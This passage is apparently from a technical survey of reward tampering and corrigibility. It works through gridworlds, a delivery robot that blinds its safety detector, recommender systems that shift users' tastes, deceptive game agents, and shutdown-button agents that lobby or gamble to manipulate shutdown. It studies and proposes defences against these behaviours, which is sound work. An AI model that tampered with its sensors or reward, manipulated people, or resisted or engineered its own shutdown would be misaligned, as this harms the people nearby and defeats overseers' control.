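The stronger property refers to the environment μ, meaning the facts that determine how the world responds to the agent. A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule P(R | μ), linking environments to reward functions, for which

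P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The history then matters only as evidence about μ. Whatever the agent does, its expected future belief about μ equals its present belief, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests comparing the two properties to effects in medical trials. The agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case if the process is uninfluenceable, and no effect on average if it is unriggable.

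Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both properties with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Whether the process has either property depends on what the parents might say:

- **The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely.** The process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- **All four combinations of answers are equally likely.** The process is unriggable, since each parent has an even chance of saying "banker". But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, banking is certainly right, and if it asks the father, medicine is. No rule can link this one environment to both, so the process is not uninfluenceable.
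- **The mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The process is riggable, because the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

### An agent that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a gridworld. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother is two squares east. Money one square north is worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The agent loses 0.1 each turn. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and until then each function has a weight of one half.

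They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward function is the one the mother would name if the agent walked straight to her. They treated that answer as correct. They trained both agents with Q-learning and included the current weights in the state.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Its own score | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
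|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", asking would remove all the weight from the banker reward, and the agent could then get at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at one half each, and taking the money scores 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent therefore takes the money without asking, which avoids the evidence that would change its weights. Its true reward is −0.1, because money is worth nothing to a doctor. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope.

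When the mother is sure to say "banker", the standard agent makes an unnecessary trip to ask her. Its weight on the banker reward reaches 1 only after it has asked, so it spends five turns walking to her and then to the money. The counterfactual agent takes the money in one turn.

In the third case the agent cannot push its weights in either direction, but it can choose which parent's answer sets them. It asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it collects the wrong item.

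These results illustrate the definitions well, but they don't show that the counterfactual agent serves people better. The mother's answer is correct only because the researchers chose a default policy of walking east. If the default had been walking west, the father's answer would have been correct and the standard agent would have made no mistakes in the third case. The researchers also gave the counterfactual agent the right beliefs about what the mother would say, which a real system would have to work out.

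### Giving up reward with certainty

The pointless trip is worse than going straight to the money under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", which means that some other policy is sure to earn more under every reward function the process could select. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this.

For riggable processes the result is more complicated. A process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be replaced by others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. The main idea of the proof fits in a small example. Suppose action a leads the agent to learn reward function X, and action b leads it to learn Y. Choose the replacements so that they pay these amounts:

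| | Paid under X | Paid under Y |
|---|---|---|
| After action a | **1** | −1 |
| After action b | 2 | **0** |

Action b yields 1 more than action a under both functions. But the agent's action also selects the function, so the agent can receive only the amounts in bold, and it takes action a.

The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable agent wastes reward, since the actual reward functions may differ from the replacements. The delivery robot does waste reward, however. Over ten steps among people, blinding its detector and working fast scores 65 at a safety weight of 0.1 and −40 at 0.8. Working at the same speed with the detector intact would score 85 and −20, respectively. The robot therefore gives up 20 units of reward under either set of weights to control which set applies.

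### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent earns 1 if it wins. Before the toss, it can invert its reward, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Doing so leaves each colour equally likely to be the one that should win, so the process is unriggable. The agent inverts the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

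In an unriggable process, the agent cannot change the average weights, but it still gains if each objective gets a large weight in the cases where that objective is easy to achieve. This is why the household robot gains by setting its own switch at random, even though its process is unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) illustrates this with a ghost that has decided on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" and "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but the ghost's hidden decision now determines what either parent would answer.

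The converse offers limited reassurance, because the two processes also have the same best policy. In the chess example, suppose a hidden fact settles in advance which colour should win. The coin gives the agent that colour if it leaves its reward alone and the other colour if it inverts the reward. All the probabilities are unchanged, and the process is now uninfluenceable, but the agent's best policy is still to invert its reward and lose. Being uninfluenceable is therefore useful only if the agent's beliefs about the world are realistic enough to exclude ghosts and coins whose results depend on the agent's choice.

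According to the 2021 post, unriggable but influenceable processes also tend to be unstable. If the child learns from its mother's diary that she would say "banker", the parents' answers are no longer equally likely to favour banking, and the child can choose which parent to ask based on the answer it wants. If it finds the ghost's diary instead, its expectations for both parents change together.

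Both properties also depend on what the designer counts as the reward function. If the delivery robot's strict and lenient weightings are two separate functions, blinding the detector rigs the choice between them. But the designer could describe the whole formula, including the detector reading, as a single function. That function is certain from the start, so the process is uninfluenceable. The robot still blinds its detector, because the definitions protect the choice of weights but not the measurements that go into the reward. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* makes this objection with a reward for how much a human teacher smiles. The reward function never changes, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

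### Weights that would have held under a default policy

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy π₀ and sets the reward function by what the process would have concluded if the agent had followed it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The agent does not have to follow the default policy. Its reward function can be pictured as written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward function itself. If it must maximize what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, replacing the paper does not change its objective.

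Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to the robot that gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Their default policy is to check every guest's ID. This would be a poor way to run the door, but it would give a wristband to every adult and no one else. The reward for serving a drink now depends on whether the guest would have a wristband after an ID check, and therefore on whether the guest is an adult. The robot can't change whether a guest is an adult, and has to estimate it from the guest's appearance and any correction by a human.

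The table shows the expected total reward for each choice at the door, assuming the robot then acts optimally at the bar. The values for checking ID are from Armstrong and O'Rourke, and the others follow from the same assumptions.

| Guest | Give a wristband | Refuse a wristband | Check ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks adult | 0.333 | 0.327 | −0.333 |
| Looks young | −0.007 | 0 | −0.667 |

The robot now gives wristbands only to guests who look adult. Underage drinkers are as common as with the door reward alone, because appearance predicts age poorly. But the robot now has a reason to learn guests' ages. If the penalty for an ID check fell from 1 to below one third, it would check everyone. Under the original reward, it would have given everyone a wristband even if checks had carried no penalty.

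The method works well here because the default policy reveals the relevant fact and is easy to simulate. The delivery robot gains nothing by blinding its detector under either of two default policies, but its safety depends on which one is chosen. If the default is to wait in an empty depot, the detector would report nobody, so the safety weight is 0.1 all day and the robot works unsafely fast in every crowd. If the default is to drive down the busiest street with the detector uncovered, the weight is 0.8 all day, so the robot works slowly and safely among people but still works fast on an empty street.

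Simulation is harder when the evidence comes from people. A chatbot would have to predict what its user would have written in reply to messages it never sent. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn to make such predictions if the mechanisms that produce the reward function are stable and work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. Armstrong and colleagues add that someone has to define the terms of the process, since even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent".

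An algebraic correction can also make a process unriggable, by adding or subtracting reward functions until every action leads to the same average reward function as the default action. However, it can produce strange weights. Suppose the default action always selects the first of two reward functions, while another action leaves the choice to chance. After the correction, the second action can lead to weights of 1.5 on the first function and −0.5 on the second. If the first function measured safety and the second measured task performance, the negative weight would reward the agent for failing at its task.

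### Learning the intended reward directly

The other approach, direct learning, uses no default policy. The agent maximizes the reward its user intends and treats everything the user does or says as evidence about that reward. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it visits the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy.

Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason such an agent can have to influence the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. This result depends on the same three assumptions as the one for TI-considering agents, with the user's data in place of the stored weights.

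The weak point is the likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of evidence under each possible intended reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the likelihood by comparing predictions with results, and the designer has to supply it. Suppose the delivery robot initially puts the probability of people on the street at 50%, so its estimated safety weight is 0.45, and a working detector is right 95% of the time. If the detector reports nobody, the probability of people falls to 5% and the weight falls to 0.135.

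A covered detector reports nobody whether or not people are there. If the likelihood accounts for this, the robot learns nothing from the report and its weight stays at 0.45. But the designer may write the formula as if the detector always works, while the robot learns from experience that a covered detector never reports people. The robot can then predict that covering the detector will lower its weight to 0.135, and the process is riggable again.

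People are harder to model than detectors. A common assumption is that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, according to a fixed formula. Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with. Three recent papers describe further difficulties:

- According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what a robot should infer from a single human action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done in other situations.
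- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well, so their early choices can be misleading.
- *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that these methods allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether a utility function is the right way to describe human values.

Both approaches also need a fact that stays fixed. If the agent can change what a person wants, as in the examples of Bob and Diana, there may be no such fact to learn. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such cases and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

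### Late corrections and forceful questions

An agent whose weights depend on a fixed fact may disregard a person who later tries to change them. A direct learning agent ignores any correction that it judges uninformative. This is useful if the correction is a mistake, but an agent with a wrong likelihood may also ignore a good correction. An agent with default-policy weights ignores corrections that nobody would have made under the default. Suppose a warehouse robot's caution level should rise after each near miss, and its default policy is to stand still. The robot would have no near misses if it stood still, so its caution level never rises, however many near misses it actually has.

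Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider default-policy weights unsuitable when people want to control the agent through the variable itself. If a staff member took a wristband away from a drunk adult, the robot would still have a reason to serve that guest. They also propose a reward that counts only guests whose ID a human has checked. The robot can't affect whom the human checks, so it gains nothing from extra wristbands, but at the bar it still serves only guests wearing one.

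Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to choose between weights the agent cannot steer and weights people can easily correct. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its weights by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process would never change. The agent then has no reason to resist people replacing the process, for instance with one that holds the present weights fixed.

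Neither approach removes the agent's incentive to gather information. This incentive is often welcome. *CRED* (2026), for example, describes a system that estimates a person's reward weights by choosing the most informative pair of possible behaviours and asking the person to compare them. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might also interrogate its user by force. The theory only prevents the agent from choosing which answer it gets.

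An assistant may also gather information by interfering with what a person sees. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), this may be the assistant's best policy if the person considers only the immediate reward of each decision, because the interference makes their choices reveal more about their preferences. For example, the assistant might hide one option to see which of the others they pick. The paper proves that this incentive disappears if the person acts optimally or has a separate channel for communicating their preferences. For a robot that is unsure how much safety should count, this channel could simply be a setting that its user can change at any time, as long as the robot treats the setting as evidence and cannot change it itself.

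## Leaving out effects that pass through the weight variable

Setting the weights by what would have happened under a default policy is one case of a more general method, which Farquhar and colleagues call path-specific objectives. The designer picks any variable that the agent should not use for its own ends, and the agent chooses its actions as if that variable would follow its default course whatever it did. Effects that reach the reward by other routes still count.

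The post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) contains an earlier version, based on an idea of Chris Olah's. In its example, an AI system could rewrite the program that calculates its reward. The system maximizes its reward but ignores any effect its action has through the program's source code, so it gains nothing by changing the program to calculate a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea from single decisions to long tasks, where the protected variable and the rest of the world keep affecting each other.

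### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Leaving beliefs out of the reward does not protect them, as in the case of the recommender system rewarded for clicks.

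A reward can be hard to write because people may disagree about which beliefs are better, or because the law may forbid deliberate influence, as it can with market prices. With objective weights, the reward is often hard to enforce, since an agent that changes its reward function may also shrink the penalty for changing it. Suppose the delivery robot's safety reward includes a penalty of 40 for blinding the detector. At a safety weight of 0.8, the penalty reduces the robot's reward by 32. If the weight has already fallen to 0.1 when the penalty is applied, it reduces the reward by only 4.

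For the method to make an agent safe, the variable must also be stable against side effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in software. If users have to type "Delete my repo" before deleting their files, they are unlikely to delete them by accident, but the phrase does not stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit variables with this kind of protection. A detector on a high mast might qualify if the robot could cover it deliberately but would rarely do so by chance.

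### Scoring an action against a default

To score an action a, the designer also chooses a default action ā. The calculation predicts the values Z_ā that the delicate variables would take after ā. It then predicts everything else as it would be after a, with the delicate variables held at Z_ā. An ordinary agent maximizes E(U(a, Z_a)), where U is the total reward. A path-specific agent maximizes

E(U(a, Z_ā))

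For later steps, the calculation assumes that the agent will follow the policy it currently expects to follow. Strictly, the objective is this score minus the score of ā, but subtracting the same amount from every action's score does not change which action is best. On a causal diagram, the method deletes the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from the robust state. No path then runs from an action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

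Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy, which requires a good model of the whole system. Armstrong and colleagues' default-policy weights are an example. Without such a model, the designer can use a rule for how the variable usually drifts, such as how busy a street gets at each hour. The simplest option is to assume that the variable keeps its present value, which works if the variable changes little. Current-weight evaluation makes this assumption about the weights.

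Carey and colleagues proposed a fixed-state version for a recommender system. The system would earn reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The model must not include the effects of changing opinions, so they suggested training it on data from users who each saw only one post.

Whichever method the designer chooses, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. A poor estimate that meets this condition still removes the incentive, but it can produce unsuitable weights. For the two-wheeled robot, a designer might want to protect β, the weight on balance, even though tilt itself is not delicate because a reward for staying upright is easy to write. If the default is to switch off the motors, the robot falls over and β rises to 1, so navigation no longer counts. If β instead keeps its present value, which is about 0.03 at the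 robot's average tilt on hardware, balance counts for only about 3% of the weighted sum, even in imagined futures where the robot is toppling.

### Two ways to cut the delivery robot's diagram

Suppose the delivery robot chooses once, for the next ten steps, where to work, how fast to work and whether to cover its detector. It can reach either a crowded or an empty street without losing reward. The table gives its predicted return under the ordinary objective and under three path-specific ones. In every default, the detector stays uncovered.

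| Plan | Ordinary objective | All paths to the weight cut, default in the crowd | All paths to the weight cut, default on the empty street | Only the direct path to the detector cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street, fast | 90 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Crowd, slow | 8 | 8 | 36 | 8 |
| Crowd, fast | −20 | −20 | 85 | −20 |
| Crowd, fast, detector blinded | 65 | −40 | 65 | −40 |
| Most reward it would give up to reach the empty street | 25 | 12 | 5 | 82 |

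Cutting every path to the weight removes the gain from blinding the detector under either default. Like freezing the weight, it also removes most of the robot's reason to avoid people. The robot would give up at most 12 or 5 to reach the empty street, depending on the default, compared with 82 if its detector were out of reach. The remaining incentive comes from the safety reward itself, which is lower when the robot works fast near people.

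Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found a similar drawback in two small games. In the first, an agent that is strong nine times in ten must retreat or defend, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent learns to defend even when weak, which deceives the opponent. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the path from the agent's choice to the opponent's decision, the agent learned the honest policy of retreating when weak. In the second game, the agent knows a number that another player must guess, and it can earn reward only by influencing the guess. With the path to the guess removed, the agent learned nothing, because every policy scored the same.

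Another method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with a better policy that passes a check for deception. This produced the best honest policy in both games. But the check has to cover every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger problems, and someone has to define the forbidden behaviour precisely. The delivery robot's designer could define covering the detector, but manipulating a user's beliefs would be much harder to define.

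The definition of a path-specific objective allows the designer to delete fewer arrows. This has a precedent in fairness research, where some definitions treat a decision as unfair only if a protected attribute affects it along an unfair path. In an example from Carey and colleagues, it might be acceptable for race to influence a prediction of car accidents through a person's address, if the address is reasonable to consider.

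For the delivery robot, the designer can delete only the arrow from the decision to the detector reading and keep the path through the people present. Each plan is then scored using the reading an uncovered detector would give on the chosen street. If the robot blinds its detector in the crowd, its fast work is still scored with a safety weight of 0.8, so it loses 20 and gains nothing. The empty street still scores 90, so the robot has as much reason as before to go there.

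The selective cut also leaves in place bad incentives to change who is nearby. If the robot drove at pedestrians until they left, its best return would rise from 8 to 90, minus any reward it lost in doing so. With every path cut and the default in the crowd, it would rise only from 8 to 20. To remove this incentive, the designer would need a separate node, with its own default, for people who leave because of the robot.

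Scoring a plan this way also requires knowing who is nearby when the detector is covered. A simulator can provide this information during training, but a designer with such a simulator could base the weight on who is nearby instead of on the detector's reading. The two approaches would differ only where an uncovered detector makes mistakes.

### An ice cream and a person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can clear it by pushing them into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the path-specific agent assumes it will not change.

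An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent expects the person to stay on the short path whatever the agent does, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1. In another version, the agent takes a random action one time in ten and sometimes pushes the person by accident. After an accidental push, it treats the person's new position as fixed and takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

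To evaluate this behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues rescored the agents with a penalty of 11 for each push, which was not part of the reward the agents maximized. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1, or 0.9 with random actions. An agent that always took the long path would have scored lower than 0.9, because it would have incurred the same accidental penalties without the larger reward. The result follows almost directly from the scoring rule, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty for pushing would have worked here, but their method is meant for variables where nobody can write such a penalty.

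Adapting to accidents is less desirable when the delicate variable is a detector. Suppose something has covered the delivery robot's detector, and the robot recalculates its default from the present state at every step. If the default is to leave the detector alone, the default reading is "nobody". The robot then works fast among people at a safety weight of 0.1, and uncovering the detector would not improve its score. A default that started each morning with a clear detector would avoid this, but it would also leave out any adjustment a technician made to the detector later in the day.

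### Recommendations and changing tastes

The second experiment used a simulated recommender system that Krueger and others had built for an earlier study. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the types of article the system shows them. A population of neural networks learns to recommend articles that users will click on. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones.

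Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the grounds that a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service but should not try to change people's tastes. They changed only the score that determines which networks to copy, calculating it with default preferences instead of the actual ones. They tried all three kinds of default:

- the preferences that users would have developed if the system had recommended articles at random
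- preferences that shift slightly towards each user's favourite topic at every step
- the preferences that users had at the start

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and the simulated default policy slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. This is better evidence than the ice-cream task that the method can work with few drawbacks, although the researchers knew exactly how preferences changed in their simulation.

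The drift did not stop. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations add to it by showing people more of what they already prefer. A system can therefore change its users' preferences considerably with no incentive to do so. The same could happen to a chatbot whose weights depend on the conversation. If users enjoy subjects where safety has a small weight, a chatbot that only follows their interests will spend more time on those subjects, and so more time with a small weight on safety.

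### Outcomes that no trial can show together

A path-specific score combines what happens after one action with what would have happened after another. The agent can take only one of these actions in each trial, and averaging over many trials may not be enough to estimate the score.

Suppose every path to the delivery robot's weight is cut. The robot is considering street A, and its default is street B. Trials show that each street is crowded on half of all mornings. If they are crowded on the same mornings, fast work on street A scores −2 on half of them and 9 on the rest, an average of 3.5. If they are crowded on opposite mornings, fast work on street A scores 8.5 when street A is crowded, because the quiet default street gives a lenient weight, and 2 when street A is empty, an average of 5.25. The robot cannot distinguish the two cases from trials in which it sees only the street it takes.

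The difficulty arises because the people present affect the reward along two paths, and the designer cuts only one of them. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem that effects of this kind cannot be identified by experiment, and note that this is typical of tasks with more than one step. For a single decision, the selective cut avoids the problem because it bases both the danger and the reading on the people on street A. It gives 3.5 whether or not the streets are busy on the same mornings, and the developer can estimate this value from trials with an uncovered detector.

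In a simulator, the developer can calculate the effects by replaying the same random events with a different action. Outside a simulator, calculating them requires further assumptions. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points to a set of assumptions under which a developer can infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over many interactions. The developer can then use these opinions to predict what the user would have clicked on after seeing different posts.

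Drawing the diagram is another practical obstacle. Farquhar and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that some variables, such as beliefs, are hard to observe. They consider deciding which variables are delicate to be an ethical choice. Carey and colleagues add that protecting one variable achieves little if another acts as a proxy for it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change opinions may have an incentive to change browsing habits, which could also change opinions. The step-by-step scoring in *MONA* removes the need to choose which variables to protect, but the foresight that the agent lacks then has to come from the approval score.

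### Side effects that resemble manipulation

Suppose the delivery robot earns more by stacking its parcels high, but a high stack also blocks its detector. Under a path-specific objective, the robot stacks parcels only for the sake of deliveries, but the stack still blocks the detector. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) criticizes the method for this reason. Farquhar and colleagues summarize the problem by saying that an agent may systematically influence a delicate variable that carries information about the reward, even without any incentive to do so.

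A path-specific objective changes how the robot scores its actions, but the parcels still block the real detector. Carey covers such cases by defining an impact incentive, which an agent has over a variable if every optimal policy can move that variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. A diagram admits this incentive whenever the decision affects both the variable and a reward, even if no path connects the two.

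The usual way to limit impact is to subtract a penalty that grows with the variable's distance from its baseline. Carey recommends this when designers know how the variable should behave and want the agent to defend it. For instance, if content creators are drawing users into political extremism, an impact penalty gives a recommender a reason to suppress their posts, whereas a path-specific recommender has no reason to intervene.

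The penalty works by giving the agent an incentive to control the variable, which is risky when the variable is a detector reading. Suppose the baseline policy would have taken the delivery robot into the crowd, where the detector would have reported people. On the empty street, the robot could avoid the penalty by making the detector report people who are not there. This would raise its safety weight to 0.8 and lower its reward for fast work from 9 to 2 per step, so it would gain from the false report if the penalty exceeded 7 per step.

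## Compensating the agent when its weights change

An impact penalty can give an agent a reason to control its detector, and a path-specific objective works only if the designer knows which causal paths to cut. Corrective rewards avoid both problems. The designer lets the weights change and, at each change, adds what the agent loses to its reward or subtracts what it gains. The agent's expected total reward is then the same with or without the change, so it has no reason to cause or prevent one by any means.

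### The payment formula

Suppose an agent's reward function changes from R to R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke set the payment at

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

Here V*(R) is the most reward the agent could have expected if R had stayed in force, and V(R′) is the reward it now expects under R′, given how it will behave. An agent that receives this compensation provably acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ afterwards.

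In the proof, the agent maximizes R′ after the change because it already has the payment and cannot alter it. Before the change, it expects V(R′) from later rewards and V*(R) − V(R′) from the payment. These sum to V*(R), which the agent maximizes by acting as if R would last.

This stops the wristband robot from handing out extra wristbands. Its reward function changes when it moves from the door to the bar, where a guest with a wristband is worth 1 and a guest without one is worth nothing. The payment therefore deducts 1 for each guest with a wristband, which cancels the reward at the bar. In this version V*(R) includes the penalties from the door, and only those penalties remain in the total. The robot minimizes them by giving wristbands to guests who look adult and refusing guests who look young. At the bar it still serves everyone with a wristband, because by then the deduction is fixed.

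### The delivery robot with ten steps left

Suppose the delivery robot has its lenient safety weight of 0.1 and ten steps of work left among people. Its detector is about to report them, which will raise the weight to the strict value of 0.8. The robot would earn 85 at the lenient weight but only 8 at the strict one, so the compensation for the change is 85 − 8 = 77.

| Payment when the safety weight rises | Return if the robot leaves the detector alone | Return if it blinds the detector first |
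|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 65 |
| 77 (exact) | 85 | 65 |
| 53.9 (30% too small) | 61.9 | 65 |
| 100.1 (30% too large) | 108.1 | 65 |

With the exact payment, the robot loses 20 by blinding the detector and gains nothing. If the payment is 30% too small, keeping the lenient weight is worth 23.1, more than the 20 it loses, so the robot again benefits from blinding the detector. If the payment is 30% too large, the robot gains 23.1 when the weight rises, so it would give up almost that much to trigger a detector that had failed to detect anyone.

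The right compensation depends on where the robot is and how much time is left. On an empty street, fast work for ten steps earns 90 at the lenient weight and 20 at the strict one, so the compensation should be 70. Always giving 77 would let the robot gain 7 by triggering the detector with nobody there. In the crowd, the right compensation falls by 7.7 with every step. A constant bonus, like the 11 per step that balanced the two regimes earlier, cannot adjust to these changes.

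The designer also has to apply the formula in both directions. Suppose the robot receives 77 when its weight rises but loses nothing when the weight falls. It can collect the 77, blind the detector and work fast, for a total of 77 − 20 + 85 = 142. If the designer deducts 77 when the weight falls, the same plan totals 65.

With payments in both directions, the robot always acts as if its current weights will last. It therefore has little reason to avoid crowds while its weight is lenient, as with a TI-ignoring agent.

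### How exact the payment has to be

Undercompensating the agent is harmless as long as the shortfall is smaller than the agent's loss from manipulation. The compensation of 77 can be up to 26% too small if the agent loses 20 by blinding the detector, but only 6.5% too small if it loses 5. With a hundred steps left, the compensation would be 770, and a loss of 20 would offset an error of only 2.6%.

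*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent will give up some utility to keep people from pressing the button if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to get them to press it if the reward is too high. The paper notes that the reward must be closer to the exact value when the agent has to give up less to manipulate people.

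The wristband robot's compensation must be almost exact, because giving a wristband to a guest who looks young gains the robot 297 times as much at the bar as it loses at the door. If the compensation leaves more than 1/297 of the bar reward uncancelled, or about 0.34%, the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband. If it deducts over 0.34% too much, the robot refuses wristbands even to guests who look adult.

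*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows the same sensitivity in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop their production. After that, it loses 2 for each one. The public presses the button after six steps unless the agent lobbies to change the timing, and each step of lobbying uses a tenth of the factory's output for that step. Holtman varied the reward for each electric car made after the press. When it was 2, the agent never lobbied. When it was 1.5, the agent spent five steps lobbying to delay the press, and when it was 2.5, the agent spent two steps lobbying to bring it forward.

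These examples assume that the agent knows the true values. If it doesn't, Armstrong and O'Rourke specify that the payment should use the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot and the payment formula both use 60 instead of 85 as the value of ten steps at the lenient weight. The payment is then 52, and the robot estimates that it gains nothing from blinding the detector. But an error creates an incentive when the agent can predict it. If the robot learns from experience that the lenient weight yields 85 while the formula still uses 60, it expects 60 from leaving the detector alone and 65 from blinding it.

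### Neglected brakes and convenient detours

An exact payment also compensates the agent for losses caused by its own neglect. Suppose the delivery robot's brakes are worn, so that it needs three steps to slow down when its safety weight rises. During those steps it earns −2 instead of 0.8, and its return at the strict weight falls from 8 to −0.4. The payment rises from 77 to 85.4, so the total is still 85. The robot therefore won't service its brakes if doing so means giving up any reward, even though the payment doesn't help the people it might hit.

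Soares and colleagues prove in general that their shutdown agent will not make any sacrifice, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down properly. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery has no reason to spend even a moment making the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

The agent has no reason to protect the payment mechanism either. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that deleting the payment would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times V(R′), for a small positive ε, so that the agent keeps a small stake in its later reward. But this makes the payment deliberately inexact. For the wristband robot, any ε above 1/297 brings back the extra wristbands. For the delivery robot, an ε of 0.01 makes working brakes worth only 0.084.

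Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, discuss a repair called causal indifference, which they credit to Taylor. The agent prepares for both possible instructions but ignores any effect it has on which one it receives. The delivery robot could score each plan by averaging its returns at the strict and lenient weights, regardless of what the plan does to the detector. Blinding the detector would then lose 20 and gain nothing, while servicing the brakes would gain 4.2. Because this objective is path-specific, it leaves the robot little reason to avoid crowds. Carey and Everitt add that causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to keep people properly informed, and a person who lacks information may not know when to intervene.

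*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that can avoid the place where people can shut it down. Its reward function has a sign error in one case in ten. A simple version of indifference gives the system, when it shuts down, the reward it would have received by continuing from that place. If a detour around the place would slightly lower its reward, the faulty system stays on the normal route and people can shut it down. If the detour would slightly raise its reward, perhaps because the system can reuse parts of the shutdown equipment, it takes the detour, and the average outcome for people is negative whatever instructions they give.

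The delivery robot has the same weakness. It would take a crowded route where its detector doesn't work if that route earned 0.1 more. Carey considers raising the payment to match what the system could earn by avoiding shutdown, but if the system were exactly indifferent, its choice would often be undefined. The system could let a person break the tie, but it would then have to defer whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of making it autonomous.

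### Pressing the button after bad luck

Another objection is that the agent can inflate the designer's calculation of what it would have earned without the change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the compensation raises the agent's expected reward after a button press to its average reward when the button is not pressed. Suppose an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average reward without a press is 10, and the agent receives the equivalent of 10 after tails as well.

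The agent behaves as if the arm made heads certain. Soares and colleagues point out that the preferred outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely, so such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it loses. If it couldn't reach the shutdown button, it might commit to doing damage after a loss so that people would press the button.

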